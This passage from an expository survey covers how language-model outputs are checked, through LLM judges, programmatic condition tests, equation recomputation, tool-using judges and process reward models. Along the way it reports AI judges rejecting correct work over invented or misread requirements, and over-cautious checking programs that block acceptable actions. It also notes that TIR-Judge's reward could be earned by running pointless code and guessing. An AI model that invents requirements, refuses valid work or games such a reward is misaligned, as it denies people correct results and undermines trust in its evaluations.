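| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% / 6.7% | 31.1% / 14.6% | 48.8% / 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% / 17.1% | 86.6% / 6.7% | 84.1% / 6.1% |

GPT-4o rejected about a quarter of the correct programs when it only had to give a verdict, and nearly three quarters when it also had to explain and repair. The effect was smaller or less consistent for the other judges, but all five rejected more correct programs with the longest prompt than with the shortest.

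Merely asking for an explanation seems to have made the judges stricter, perhaps because a prompt that mentions repairs implies that the solution needs them. Writing the explanation could not have influenced the verdict, because the prompts asked for the verdict first.

Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons given in 4,190 rejections of correct programs. Nearly half (48.2%) claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without an example of an input on which it would fail. Another 13.2% cited nonexistent errors at the edge of a range. About a quarter got the conditions wrong, either by adding requirements that the task didn't contain (14.1%) or by misreading the requirement (11.7%). Some of the added requirements may have been sensible, since a short description often doesn't specify what a program should do with, say, an empty list.

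One remedy would be to make the judge quote the words of the problem that set each condition. This should expose most invented requirements, but it would also discard t ≥ 0 in the particle problem, because the problem doesn't state that condition.

### Testing an answer with a program

Once somebody has listed the conditions, a program can test the answer against them. The first step is *formalisation*, translating each condition from a sentence of the problem into an expression that a program can evaluate. The program then substitutes the answer and checks whether each expression is true.

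The notebook problem needs three expressions for an answer of n notebooks:

1. The purchases cost no more than $500: 17 × 23 + 4n ≤ 500
2. The notebooks come in whole packs: n is a multiple of 5
3. One more pack would not fit: 17 × 23 + 4(n + 5) > 500

| Solution | n | Total cost | Within $500 | Whole packs | Cost with one more pack | No room for another pack | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
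| A | 30 | $511 | no | yes | $531 | yes | reject |
| B | 27 | $499 | yes | no | $519 | yes | reject |
| C | 115 | $851 | no | yes | $871 | yes | reject |
| D | 25 | $491 | yes | yes | $511 | yes | accept |

The third condition is easy to forget because the problem states it only in the words "spends the rest". A program that left it out would accept 20 notebooks, or none at all. Checking it as well leaves 25 as the only number that passes, and the program doesn't need to be given the answer.

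The program checks only the last line, so it rejects A, B and C but accepts D, as does a judge that solves the problem itself. A program that recomputes the equations in the solution can instead pass a solution that misreads the problem but calculates correctly, because it doesn't consult the problem statement. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) reports this limitation in its own checker.

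Substitution also works only when the answer must satisfy some relation. The answer to the problem about arranging the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle is a count, 56, and there is no expression to substitute it into. A program could check it only by counting the arrangements itself, which means solving the problem.

### When the checker misreads the problem too

The program's results are only as reliable as the expressions it evaluates. If whoever writes them takes $23 as the price of all 17 calculators, as solution C does, the first condition becomes 23 + 4n ≤ 500, and the third changes in the same way.

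Solution C's 115 notebooks now bring the total to $483. Although the program evaluates every expression correctly, it wrongly passes C because $483 is within the budget, 115 is a multiple of 5, and another pack would raise the cost to $503. It also wrongly rejects the correct answer of 25, which brings the total to only $123 and seems to leave room for another pack.

A judge that writes the conditions before reading the solution can still misread the problem in the same way the solution does, as can a judge that solves the problem itself. A second model could formalise the problem separately, and any difference between the two versions would mean that at least one is wrong. If a reference answer exists, running it through the program first is an even simpler check. Here the program would reject the reference answer, 25, which would reveal the faulty expressions before they were used for grading.

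However, a reference answer can't expose every fault. If the first condition said "less than $500" instead of "no more than $500", the verdicts on all four solutions would stay the same. The mistake would matter only if the school spent its entire budget. With a budget of $491, for example, the school could still buy 25 notebooks and would have nothing left, but the program would wrongly reject the answer.

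### GPT-4 and a program as checkers in 2024

Early experiments compared a language model with a program on problems whose conditions were already formal. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) had GPT-4 solve problems and then check its own answers. In the Game of 24, the solver must combine four given numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it must colour points so that no two connected points share a colour. In Blocksworld, it must plan how to restack blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the words disguised.

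When the checker rejected an answer, GPT-4 received the criticism and tried again, up to 15 times. The first two columns of figures show GPT-4's errors as a checker, and the last three show the share of 100 problems solved.

| Problem | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted | Right answers GPT-4 rejected | One attempt, no check | GPT-4 checks | Program checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% | 5% | 3% | 38% |
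| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% | 16% | 2% | 37% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% | 40% | 55% | 87% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% | 4% | 0% | 8% |

In three of the four cases, GPT-4 solved fewer problems when it checked its own answers than with no checking, because it rejected correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones. The program can't cause this loss because it never rejects a correct answer.

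Graph colouring shows that listing the conditions isn't enough. Each connection is a condition that the two points it joins must have different colours. The problem lists every connection, so none had to be remembered or inferred, yet GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. Stechly and colleagues found that its criticisms mentioned connections that didn't exist and gave points the wrong colours, often while missing the condition that the answer broke. GPT-4 accepted few incorrect colourings, but this isn't evidence of skill because it rejected nearly everything.

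The details of the program's feedback usually mattered little. When the program reported only that the answer was wrong, GPT-4 solved 36% of the Game of 24 problems and 38% of the colouring problems, about the same as when the feedback named the first error. The exception was Blocksworld, where GPT-4 solved 60% with the basic feedback and 87% when the first error was named. Stechly and colleagues also tried giving no feedback and asking the same question up to 15 times, until the program accepted an answer. This solved 28%, 40%, 68% and 9% of the four types of problem. Much of the benefit therefore came from making more attempts and having a reliable way to recognise a right answer.

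*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) turned this division of labour into a general design in which a language model proposes solutions and outside programs check them. The GPT-4 figures are now more dated than the design. By 2026, Qwen3-30B, a much smaller open model, could solve 95% of a set of Game of 24 problems without any check.

### Testing the state partway through

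That figure comes from *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a system that tests conditions while a model is still working. At regular intervals, a copy of the model reads the reasoning so far and reports its current state, such as the moves made through a maze. A program tests that state, and if the state breaks a condition, the system discards whatever the model has written since, adds a note about the problem and lets the model continue. After five failed corrections, the system returns no solution.

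To see whether the intermediate tests mattered, Bhat and colleagues compared the system with one that applied the same tests only to the finished answer. Both systems could start again, up to four rounds.

| Task | Qwen3-30B, no check | Tests on the final answer | Tests on intermediate states as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 95.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Large logic-grid puzzles | 79.2% | 97.4% | 99.5% |
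| Mazes | 88.5% | 88.8% | 97.9% |
| Questions about a map | 74.7% | 74.8% | 85.3% |
| Writing programs | 56.1% | 64.0% | 76.5% |

In the Game of 24, the answer is a full expression, so testing it covers every condition and the intermediate tests add nothing. The maze and map questions are multiple choice, so the final answer is only a letter. A program can test very little about a letter, and checking it hardly changed the results. Most of the possible errors were in the moves or positions that led to the letter.

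The notebook problem is more like the Game of 24, because a program can test all three conditions using only the number 25. In a multiple-choice version, the program couldn't test them if it received only "option C".

Bhat and colleagues also worked out how errors in the tests themselves affect the result. They treat the reasoning as a series of states that either satisfy the conditions or break one. Let a be the chance that a good state is followed by another good one, and b the chance that a bad state is followed by a good one. Over a long series,

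share of good states = b ÷ (1 − a + b)

If a model working alone stays in a good state with probability a = 0.9 and recovers from a bad one with probability b = 0.1, half its states will be good in the long run. Suppose a test then catches 80% of bad states and the model repairs 70% of those. The 20% that the test misses still recover at the old rate, so b rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58 and the share of good states rises to 85%. If the test also raises a false alarm on 20% of good states, and the model stays on course after only half of those alarms, a falls to 0.82 and the share of good states falls to 76%.

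A missed violation leaves the model no worse off than having no test, but a false alarm can make it abandon a correct path. Bhat and colleagues prove that a test with no false alarms never reduces the chance of a good state if two conditions hold. The test's feedback must repair bad states at least as often as the model would alone, and good states must be more likely to stay good than bad states are to recover.

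### How often the formalisation is wrong

A checker of this kind can make errors when it reads values from the solution or when it translates the conditions. Errors in reading values were very rare in interwhen. Bhat and colleagues compared about 12,000 extracted maze states with the true ones and found 5 wrong and 15 missing. When a value was missing, the program gave no verdict and the model carried on. A small model that extracted values such as phone numbers from users' messages made no errors in 398 cases.

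Translating the conditions is harder to get right, and their tests on customer service show why. An AI agent handled 114 telephone-company cases under a written policy, and Claude Opus 4.7 turned the policy's rules into programs that checked the agent's work. With Qwen3-30B as the agent, 32.2% of attempts succeeded without checks and 42.1% with the programs. The success rate rose to 71.1% after the researchers read a small number of the agent's runs and added rules that the policy had left out or stated badly. It reached 87.7% when they also checked that the agent had done everything the customer's request called for.

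In one case, the policy allowed a top-up of "at most" 2 gigabytes of data, but the tasks required exactly 2. A perfect translation of the policy would still have allowed the wrong amounts. "At most" also matters in the notebook problem, where a program that required the purchases to cost exactly $500 would reject every possible answer. The extra rules came from runs on the same kind of task, so they might help less elsewhere, but the size of the gain suggests that the written policy described the tasks' requirements poorly.

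Proof can remove only part of this uncertainty. In another version, the model wrote each rule as a formal specification in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs, and then wrote a checking program with a proof that it matched the specification. This version succeeded in 83.8% of attempts, slightly fewer than the 87.7% for ordinary programs that people had validated. The proof guarantees that the program matches the specification, but a person must still check that the specification matches the English sentence.

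Vague rules caused false alarms. One set of safety guidelines warned against using tools before obtaining the necessary information but did not specify what information was necessary. The programs written from these guidelines were overly cautious and sometimes blocked acceptable actions. Jin and Chen's judges similarly rejected programs over requirements that nobody had set.

None of these figures measures how often a model mistranslates a condition. The 5 errors in 12,000 concern values that the program already required, and the success rates combine the effects of bad translations and bad policies. Jin and Chen's code-review study roughly indicates how often models misunderstand a requirement. Its five judges gave around 7,000 explained verdicts on correct programs. Of these, 492 (about 7%) were rejections based on a misread requirement, and another 589 (about 8%) were rejections based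 on an invented one. The judges include two small open models and none from late 2026, and a model might misread less often when it has to write a condition as code. But even a fraction of that error rate would far exceed the rate at which interwhen misread a maze.

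## Recomputing the written equations with a program

A program can also test the equations inside a solution. An error repeated in later steps doesn't affect the check, because the program calculates 17 × 23 afresh however often the solution uses 371. It is harder to find the equations in ordinary text and decide which of them can be tested.

### How the check works

Elimelech and colleagues built such a check for solutions that a model is still writing. It uses no second language model and follows these steps:

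1. Scan each new piece of text for completed mathematical expressions, using fixed patterns.
2. Split chains, so that a = b = c becomes a = b and b = c.
3. Discard definitions, equations to be solved and very short expressions.
4. Evaluate both sides with SymPy, a program for algebra. If the equation has variables, substitute sampled values first.
5. Return one of four outcomes: holds, fails, not evaluable or timeout. Only "fails" counts as an error.

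The program tests every equation by itself, without looking at the problem or the earlier steps.

Step 3 uses rough rules to decide which equations to discard. An equation with a single symbol on one side, such as x = θ/A, probably defines that symbol. An equation whose two sides contain different variables, such as x² + 2x + 1 = 0, is probably there to be solved. Both rules also discard some real errors. If a student working on the moving-particle problem wrote the velocity as v = 6t² − 6t + 12, with the wrong last sign, the program would miss the error because v stands alone. It would also miss sin²x + cos²x = 2, because only one side contains x. Splitting the chains reduces the number of missed errors. From "c = 17 × 23 = 371" the program drops the definition of c but still tests 17 × 23 = 371.

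Agreement at sampled values is good evidence that an equation is true, but not proof. Two different polynomials of degree d in one variable agree at no more than d points, so random values nearly always expose a false equation between polynomials. Sampling is less reliable for other expressions. For example, √(x²) = x is true for every positive x but false for every negative x, so a program that samples only positive values will accept it.

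The comparison also needs a tolerance, because computers round numbers. Elimelech and colleagues follow *ASyMOB* (2025), a benchmark of symbolic mathematics, in counting two values as equal if they differ by less than 0.002%. A false equation will pass if its two sides are closer than that.

Sampling can also cause false alarms. If x is a length, √(x²) = x is correct, but a program that isn't restricted to nonnegative values may try x = −3 and reject the equation.

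### The check on the notebook problem

With their working written out as equations, the four flawed solutions to the notebook problem give these results:

| Solution | Written equations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 17 × 23 = 371; 500 − 371 = 129; 6 × 5 = 30 | first equation fails |
| B | 17 × 23 = 391; 500 − 391 = 109; 109 ÷ 4 = 27.25 | all hold |
| C | 500 − 23 = 477; 23 × 5 = 115 | all hold |
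| D | 17 × 23 = 391; 500 − 391 = 119; 5 × 5 = 25 | second equation fails |

The program catches A and D and identifies the faulty equation in each. It passes B and C, whose equations are all true. The test of the problem's conditions missed only D, so the two checks together reject all four.

However, the program can catch a slip only if it appears in an equation. If solution D said "after paying $391, the school has $119 left", the program would have nothing to test.

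### Repairing solutions, and what that implies for grading

Elimelech and colleagues used the check to repair solutions rather than grade them. When an equation fails, their system returns the model to the faulty step and adds a note, much as interwhen does. The note gives the value of each side of the equation. For 17 × 23 = 371, it would include 391, so in plain arithmetic the model receives the correct result as well as the location of the error. The system interrupts the model at most three times per problem.

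They ran three open models on 2,700 easy and intermediate problems from ASyMOB, five times each with the check and five times without.

| Model | Correct without check | Correct with check | Answers interrupted | Gain among flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% | 10.2 points |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% | 6.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% | 6.0 points |

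The answers became 6% to 7% longer, and each check took about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

To find the source of the gains, the researchers also ran the program on the finished answers from the unchecked runs and noted which ones it flagged. Accuracy rose only among flagged answers. For Qwen3-30B, about 82% of the net gain came from problems that the model already solved in some unchecked runs but not in others. The experiment had no condition with interruptions at random points, so it can't separate the effect of locating the error from that of making the model look again.

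The run on finished answers is close to what a judge would do, and its results are less encouraging. Depending on the model, the program found a failed equation in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers. A judge that relied on the program alone would therefore accept the other 28% to 78%, even in symbolic mathematics, where solutions consist largely of equations.

It would also reject many correct answers. The program flagged at least 53% of Qwen3-30B's answers. About 38% of the model's unchecked answers were wrong, and if the program flagged 72% of those, wrong answers account for only 27 flags per 100 answers. The other 26 or more flagged answers must have been correct, which is about 40% of all the correct ones. Some of these flags probably mark real slips that the model later corrected or that didn't affect the answer, as in solution D, and others are false alarms. Elimelech and colleagues don't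 separate the two. A failed equation therefore gives a judge good reason to reread that line, but not to fail the whole solution.

### False alarms from rounding, units and the equals sign

Many false alarms come from how people and models write numbers. Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) had to deal with this in *ENGTRACE*, a benchmark of engineering problems they have since updated, because engineering solutions are full of rounded values and units.

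**Rounding.** If a solution contains 245 ÷ 45 = 5.44, the written answer differs from the exact value, 5.444…, by 0.08%, which is forty times the 0.002% limit in ASyMOB. A wider limit would accept this rounded answer, but also many arithmetic errors. Even 0.002% is too loose for long whole numbers. For example, 123,456 × 789 is 97,406,784, but a solution that gave 97,406,794 would pass because it is off by only 0.00001%.

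Gull and colleagues instead check whether the stated result is correctly rounded to the number of digits shown. Under this rule 5.44 passes, but 5.45 and the long product with one wrong digit fail. They also allow for numbers the solution has already rounded. If a solution shortens √2 to 1.41 and then writes 2 × 1.41 = 2.828, the printed numbers give 2.82. But 1.41 could stand for anything from 1.405 to 1.415, so the product could be anything from 2.81 to 2.83, and 2.828 passes.

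They compared several rules on solutions with correct final answers, in which engineers had marked every wrong step:

| Rule for accepting a result | Flagged steps that were wrong | Wrong steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rounding, with allowances | 81.7% | 42.7% |
| Correct rounding, no allowances | 58.1% | 64.6% |
| Within 0.1% | 34.5% | 10.7% |
| Within 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% |

The percentage limits did worse on both counts. They missed most slips, because a slip behind a correct answer is usually small, and most of what they did flag was not an error. Gull and colleagues chose their rule using these same solutions, so the results may make it look better than it is. But the rule also did well on new solutions, where 171 of the 189 flags on which an expert reached a decision were real slips.

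**Units.** In "1.5 m × 2 = 300 cm", a program that ignores the units compares 3 with 300. It needs to apply the conversion factor, here 100, before comparing, but doing this without reading the units can let errors through. Gull and colleagues accept a final answer that matches after multiplying or dividing by a factor from a fixed list, whatever unit the solution states, so an answer that is wrong by a factor of exactly 1,000 would pass.

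People often use the equals sign to mean "and then". A student who writes 17 × 20 = 340 + 51 = 391 has multiplied 17 by 23 correctly, but a program that splits the chain at each equals sign gets the false equation 17 × 20 = 340 + 51. No sensible numerical tolerance would accept it, because the two sides are 340 and 391. The program could instead accept an equation if the left side equals the first number on the right, which would pass this chain and still catch 17 × 20 = 350 + 51.

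Rounding down to whole packs causes a similar problem. Solution C might include 477 ÷ 20 = 23, because the school can't buy part of a pack. The exact value is 23.85, which rounds to 24, so the rounding rule would reject this sensible step and still miss the misread price. The correct solution could include 109 ÷ 20 = 5 and pass, but only because 5.45 rounds down. Accepting either neighbouring whole number would prevent the false rejection, but it would also let through any error smaller than 1.

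### Translating prose into checkable statements

A program that checks only the written equations misses everything that a solution says in words. Some systems therefore have a language model formalise each step before a program checks it.

*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (Zhou and Zhang, 2025) describes a system called MATH-VF. One model rewrites the problem and solution in a simple logical language and records which earlier statements each conclusion depends on, almost always four or fewer. A second model, the critic, receives one conclusion at a time with only those statements. It can send algebra to SymPy and logical conditions to Z3, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. The critic then decides whether the conclusion follows.

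DeepSeek-V3 filled both roles in a test on four models' solutions to 500 competition problems. MATH-VF correctly judged whether a solution contained an error in 92.4% to 95.7% of cases, depending on which model had written the solutions. The same model reading the original text without tools was correct in 87.9% to 90.6% of cases. These figures look high partly because most of the solutions were correct. DeepSeek-V3 answered 89.5% of the problems correctly. If a correct answer counts as a correct solution, a judge that accepted all of DeepSeek-V3's solutions would have scored 89.5% on them, the same as the text-only critic.

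On ProcessBench, MATH-VF had an average F1 of 74.1, compared with 78.3 for the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. The trained reward model scored 10 points higher on grade-school problems, and MATH-VF scored slightly higher on OlympiadBench. Zhou and Zhang give no ProcessBench score for the text-only critic, so it is unknown how much the tools help locate errors. MATH-VF beat the text-only critic by only 0.2 to 1.9 points at picking the best of eight solutions.

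Translation can introduce new errors. Zhou and Zhang report that their translator sometimes writes statements with faulty syntax, which the tools then can't process. A statement can also be well formed and wrong, and the example they print seems to contain one. The critic has to verify that x² < y whenever f(x) < 0, where

f(x) = 3ˣx² − 3ˣy − 3ˣ + x² − y − 1

The printed factorisation is (3ˣ + 1)(x² − y + 1), but the last sign should be a minus. At x = 0 and y = 0, f is −2 and the printed product is 2. Z3 correctly confirms a condition based on the wrong factor, and the critic labels the conclusion true, although it is false at that same point, where f is negative and x² equals y. This may be a typing error in the figure, since SymPy is unlikely to return such a factorisation. But a working system would reach the same false verdict if it were given the wrong expression, and the equation check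 by Elimelech and colleagues would probably catch the error with its first sample.

Checkers for stricter languages reject far more correct solutions. Zhou and Zhang also had a model translate whole solutions into Coq, a proof language similar to Lean, and fewer than 10% of the correct solutions passed. Coq accepts a proof only if every detail is present, and ordinary solutions leave most of them out. *Safe* (2025) uses Lean but translates one step at a time and gives each step one of four states.

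### Having the solver write checkable claims

No translation is needed if the solver writes in a checkable form from the start. In *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a model solving a logic puzzle makes one claim per turn, such as "Alice, pet, Cat". A program keeps a table of what is still possible. It rejects any claim that contradicts the table, and otherwise fills in what follows, such as that nobody else has the cat. An extended version also gives a hint after each step, naming the unknown with the fewest remaining options.

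Claude Haiku solved 28 of 35 puzzles from a public collection with the checks alone, and 34 with both the checks and the hints. It solved none with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which is hard to believe for puzzles with only two or three houses. The researchers acknowledge that their program for reading answers failed on the ordinary replies of a second model, Claude Sonnet, and a similar fault may have affected Haiku's.

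The checks also contributed less than the hints. On six puzzles with three runs each, hints alone led to a correct solution every time, while checks alone did so in 72% of runs. In the failed runs, the model stopped making progress rather than contradicting itself. Ordinary reasoning already solved all eight arithmetic word problems tested, so accuracy on them could not improve.

SymStep has two drawbacks for grading. First, a judge usually can't choose how students or other models write their solutions. Second, the program tests only whether a claim is compatible with earlier ones, so it will accept an invented claim that doesn't contradict them. For example, it would accept Solution C's price of $23 for all the calculators if nobody had entered the true price.

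### Training a judge on formally checked steps

Programs can also label the examples that a process reward model learns from, before any grading begins. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called FoVer. Small models wrote solutions to formal logic problems and formal proofs about grade-school mathematics. Z3 and Isabelle, a proof checker, then labelled 40,000 steps, half as right and half as wrong. The labels need no human markers and are more reliable than estimates like Math-Shepherd's.

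Kamoi and colleagues trained two models on these steps and tested them on the ordinary prose solutions in ProcessBench. They measured the chance that a correct step gets a higher score than a wrong one, which is 50% for guessing. It rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B. When the models had to choose the best of seven solutions to mathematics problems, the gains averaged only 1.7 and 1.4 points.

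The trained models don't run a program when they grade, so they avoid translation errors but can still miscalculate. They may also learn the strictness of the formal tools. One solution to a competition problem rounded 245 ÷ 45 to 5.44 in a step. The rounding didn't affect the answer, but Llama 3.1 8B scored the step 1.00 before the training and 0.68 after it.

### Comparing the working with known intermediate values

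ENGTRACE adds a different check, which needs the correct working in advance. Each of its 150 templates is code that generates an engineering problem together with every intermediate value of one correct solution. Gull and colleagues search a model's solution for these values, accepting anything within 0.5%, and ask a language-model judge only about those they can't find. In the notebook problem, these values would include 391 and 109. Solution A contains neither, and Solution D lacks 109.

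Giving credit for each value in the reference solution can penalise a correct solution that takes another route. One problem asks for the vorticity, or local rotation, of a flow at a point. The reference solution calculates two intermediate values there and combines them. One model simplified the formula to 3x, then got the correct answer, 3.9, in a single step. It received credit for only one of the three expected values.

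The arithmetic check works without a reference. In solutions by 11 models, it flagged slips like the one in solution D in 0.6% to 23.2% of the solutions with correct answers, depending on the model. These rates don't rank the models by arithmetic accuracy, because some models write out far more calculations than others. Qwen3-235B, which had the highest rate, showed about ten checkable calculations per solution, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had the lowest, showed about three.

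In 300 solutions that experts marked step by step, 87% of the check's flags were right, but it found only 32% of the wrong steps.

To learn what causes wrong answers, Gull and colleagues had three engineers read each of 137 answers from four models that their program had rejected. The engineers looked for the most fundamental error first and chose "calculation" only if the set-up, formulas, units and signs were all correct. By majority, 87 answers had a calculation error, 39 had a conceptual fault, such as a wrong formula or an invented constant, and 4 had a wrong sign. The other 7 contained no error, so the program had wrongly rejected them. Conceptual faults were rarer on easy problems. Two of the models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 26B, were running without extended reasoning, and calculation errors made up about three quarters of their errors. Both became much more accurate with reasoning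 on, so calculation errors may be a smaller share of those that remain.

No fixed check in ENGTRACE can detect a solution that states a wrong rule but calculates with the right one. The hydraulic radius of a channel, for instance, is its cross-sectional area A divided by its wetted perimeter P. The researchers took a correct solution and changed one line to read

R = P / A = 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864

The area is 6.48 and the perimeter is 7.5, so the calculation uses the correct rule and only the letters are wrong. The division and the final answer are correct, and every intermediate value matches.

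Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated rules of this kind, and their fixed checks caught none. Four language-model judges, each shown one step at a time, did somewhat better. Grok 4.6 caught the most, 22, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 8. The judges did much better on 60 planted one-digit slips, of which Grok caught 52 and the others caught 43 each. None objected to the original versions of the altered steps.

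## Judges that write and run code

The fixed checks in ENGTRACE run the same tests on every solution, whereas a *tool-using judge* writes a program with its own tests for the solution under review, runs it and reads the output before giving a verdict.

For the notebook problem, a judge that can run code could write a program that recalculates the written equations, tests the final answer against the conditions, or finds the answer by trying every number of notebooks. None of these programs alone catches all four flawed solutions, so the judge may still miss an error because it wrote the wrong program.

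### The loop and the reward in TIR-Judge

Xu and colleagues trained a tool-using judge, TIR-Judge, from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. It works in a loop:

1. The judge reasons in words about what it needs to check.
2. It writes a Python program.
3. A separate environment runs the program and returns the output, or the last line of the error message if the program fails.
4. The judge reads the output, then either goes back to the first step or gives its verdict.

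When it judges a single answer, the verdict is a score from 1 to 10.

Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the attempts with high rewards more likely. The reward for one attempt is

reward = C × (0.1 + 0.9 × T × F)

where each letter stands for 1 or 0:

- C is 1 if the judge prefers the right answer. When it scores answers one at a time, the right answer must get the higher score.
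- T is 1 if every program ran without an error and the judge ran no more than three.
- F is 1 if the reply has the required layout. On questions about safety or general helpfulness, the judge must also have run no code.

The reward is 1 for a correct verdict with clean tool use, 0.1 for a correct verdict after a failed program, and 0 for a wrong verdict. The formula doesn't measure whether the program tested anything relevant, so a judge that ran a pointless line of code and then guessed correctly would get the full reward.

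For most of the mathematics problems, a program marked an answer right if its final result matched a known solution. Solution D would be marked right despite its false subtraction, so the judge would gain nothing by detecting the error.

One version of TIR-Judge was first trained on about 10,000 examples generated by a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other, TIR-Judge-Zero, was trained without a stronger model's examples. Its training alternated between reinforcement learning and imitating its own successful attempts, favoring short ones that used few programs. It performed about as well as the first version but cost roughly twice as much to train ($690 versus $340 at 8 billion parameters).

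### Counting the letter O

Code has an obvious advantage in one of Xu and colleagues' examples. The judge has to choose between two replies to a prompt that asks for a letter to a friend, written entirely in capitals and using the letter O at least 40 times.

TIR-Judge wrote a program with two tests. One counted the Os, and the other checked whether the text matched an all-capitals copy of itself. Reply A had 58 Os and reply B had 60, so both passed the first test. Only A was entirely in capitals, and the judge chose A.

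Qwen3-8B, working without code, tried to count the Os sentence by sentence. It found one in "MY DEAREST FRIEND", which has none, and two in the next sentence, which has five. Its subtotals for A add up to 26, but it gave the total as 23. Its total for B was 20, and it then wrote that 20 was more than 23 and chose B.

The program avoided the errors in counting, adding and comparing. But the count alone would not have helped, since B had slightly more Os than A. The judge got the right result because it also tested the capitals.

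### Offering a tool without training

Simply giving a model a code tool doesn't necessarily make it a better judge. Xu and colleagues tested this on pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong. The table shows how often each judge preferred the right answer, without and with code. A judge that guessed would score about 50%, because tied scores count as half.

| Judge | Mathematics, scored singly | Instructions, scored singly | Mathematics, compared directly | Instructions, compared directly |
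|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 83.1 → 81.6 | 55.2 → 49.8 | 83.1 → 83.3 | 60.7 → 62.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.2 → 72.4 | 57.4 → 34.0 | 80.2 → 85.2 | 58.4 → 60.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.5 → 86.0 | 63.9 → 73.5 | 85.5 → 87.5 | 75.0 → 84.0 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B (with code) | 88.0 | 77.8 | 94.0 | 80.8 |

The "instructions" columns cover requirements that a program can check, such as how many times the letter O appears. Code should help most there, and it did help Gemini. But Qwen3-8B fell to 34.0%, far below chance, when it scored answers one at a time.

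Xu and colleagues don't explain that drop. Faulty programs are unlikely to account for most of it, since the paper reports a syntax error rate of only about 5% for this judge. Some replies may never have reached a verdict, since on other tests Gemini sometimes kept running programs until it hit the limit and failed to finish properly.

Training removed the problem. TIR-Judge-Zero 8B started from the same Qwen3-8B model and scored 77.8% on the same task.

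### The same training with and without code

TIR-Judge had extra training as well as a tool, so its lead over Qwen3-8B doesn't show how much the tool contributed. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the reinforcement learning on the same data with code execution disabled. The version with code was more accurate at judging reasoning problems and instruction following, but the text-only version was slightly better on chat and safety, where there is little to calculate.

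This is the best evidence in the study that running code improves a judge, but a larger text-only judge can do just as well on mathematics. RRM-32B, which was trained to reason at length in words and has four times as many parameters as TIR-Judge-Zero 8B, preferred the right answer in 94.3% of the mathematics pairs, against 94.0% for the smaller judge. Even RM-R1, a text-only judge with 7 billion parameters, reached 91.2%. On instructions, RRM-32B scored 60.2%, against 80.8% for TIR-Judge-Zero 8B. Running code seems to help more with counting letters and checking formats than with ordinary mathematics.

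### What a preference for the right answer measures

These scores measure how often a judge picks the better answer, not how often it catches a particular error. A judge that used code only to solve each problem itself could score perfectly without reading any of the worked steps.

Another experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests how useful such a judge can still be. Four models each wrote 16 solutions to each of the 60 problems in the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a US high-school competition, and a judge chose one of each model's solutions per problem. The table adds up the correct answers separately for the two weaker and the two stronger solvers, so the maximum in each row is 120.

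| Solvers | One solution, no choice | Majority vote | RRM-7B (text only) | TIR-Judge-Zero 8B, scoring singly | TIR-Judge-Zero 8B, comparing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5-32B | 17 | 25 | 38 | 28 | 52 |
| Qwen3-32B (thinking) and DeepSeek-R1-distilled 8B | 90 | 96 | 96 | 97 | 96 |

With the weaker solvers, TIR-Judge often found a right answer that most of the 16 solutions had missed, but with the stronger ones it did no better than a vote among the solutions. The comparison with RRM-7B doesn't isolate the effect of running code, because the two judges were also trained differently. Comparing single-solution scoring with pairwise judging is more informative, because the judge and the solutions were the same. Access to code helped much less when the judge saw one solution at a time, as is usual in teaching and benchmarking.

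### One step checker with and without its code

To measure how many errors code helps catch, researchers need labels for individual steps. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a process reward model that could use such labels directly. For each step, the model writes an analysis and then a program, reads the program's output, and gives the probability that the step is right. With results averaged over several runs, the 7-billion-parameter version scored higher on ProcessBench than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B.

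Its training labels had to pass two tests. The first compares how often other attempts reach the right final answer from just before and just after a step:

progress = success rate after the step ÷ success rate before the step

A step counts as good if its progress is at least 0.8. The false subtraction in solution D would pass this test, as it would pass Math-Shepherd's. In the second test, the larger model QwQ-32B checks the steps with code, which would probably show that 500 − 391 is not 119. Zhao and colleagues discard every solution on which the two tests disagree, which removed about half their data. The slip would therefore not enter the training set under a false label, but the model being trained would also get no example of a harmless slip.

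In *Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data*, Tang, Zhou and Mesgar (2025) trained models of this type to check answers to questions about tables. They labelled 1,916 steps by hand, found 550 wrong, and compared the model's verdicts with and without the code stage. The table shows the percentage of steps judged correctly on four collections.

| Checker | WTQ | TabFact | CRT | SciTab |
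|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenPRM 7B, code removed | 81.0 | 80.3 | 71.6 | 75.0 |
| GenPRM 7B, with code | 91.4 | 90.1 | 77.6 | 84.9 |
| GenPRM 32B, code removed | 84.8 | 87.5 | 79.8 | 80.9 |
| GenPRM 32B, with code | 93.7 | 94.7 | 83.2 | 85.7 |
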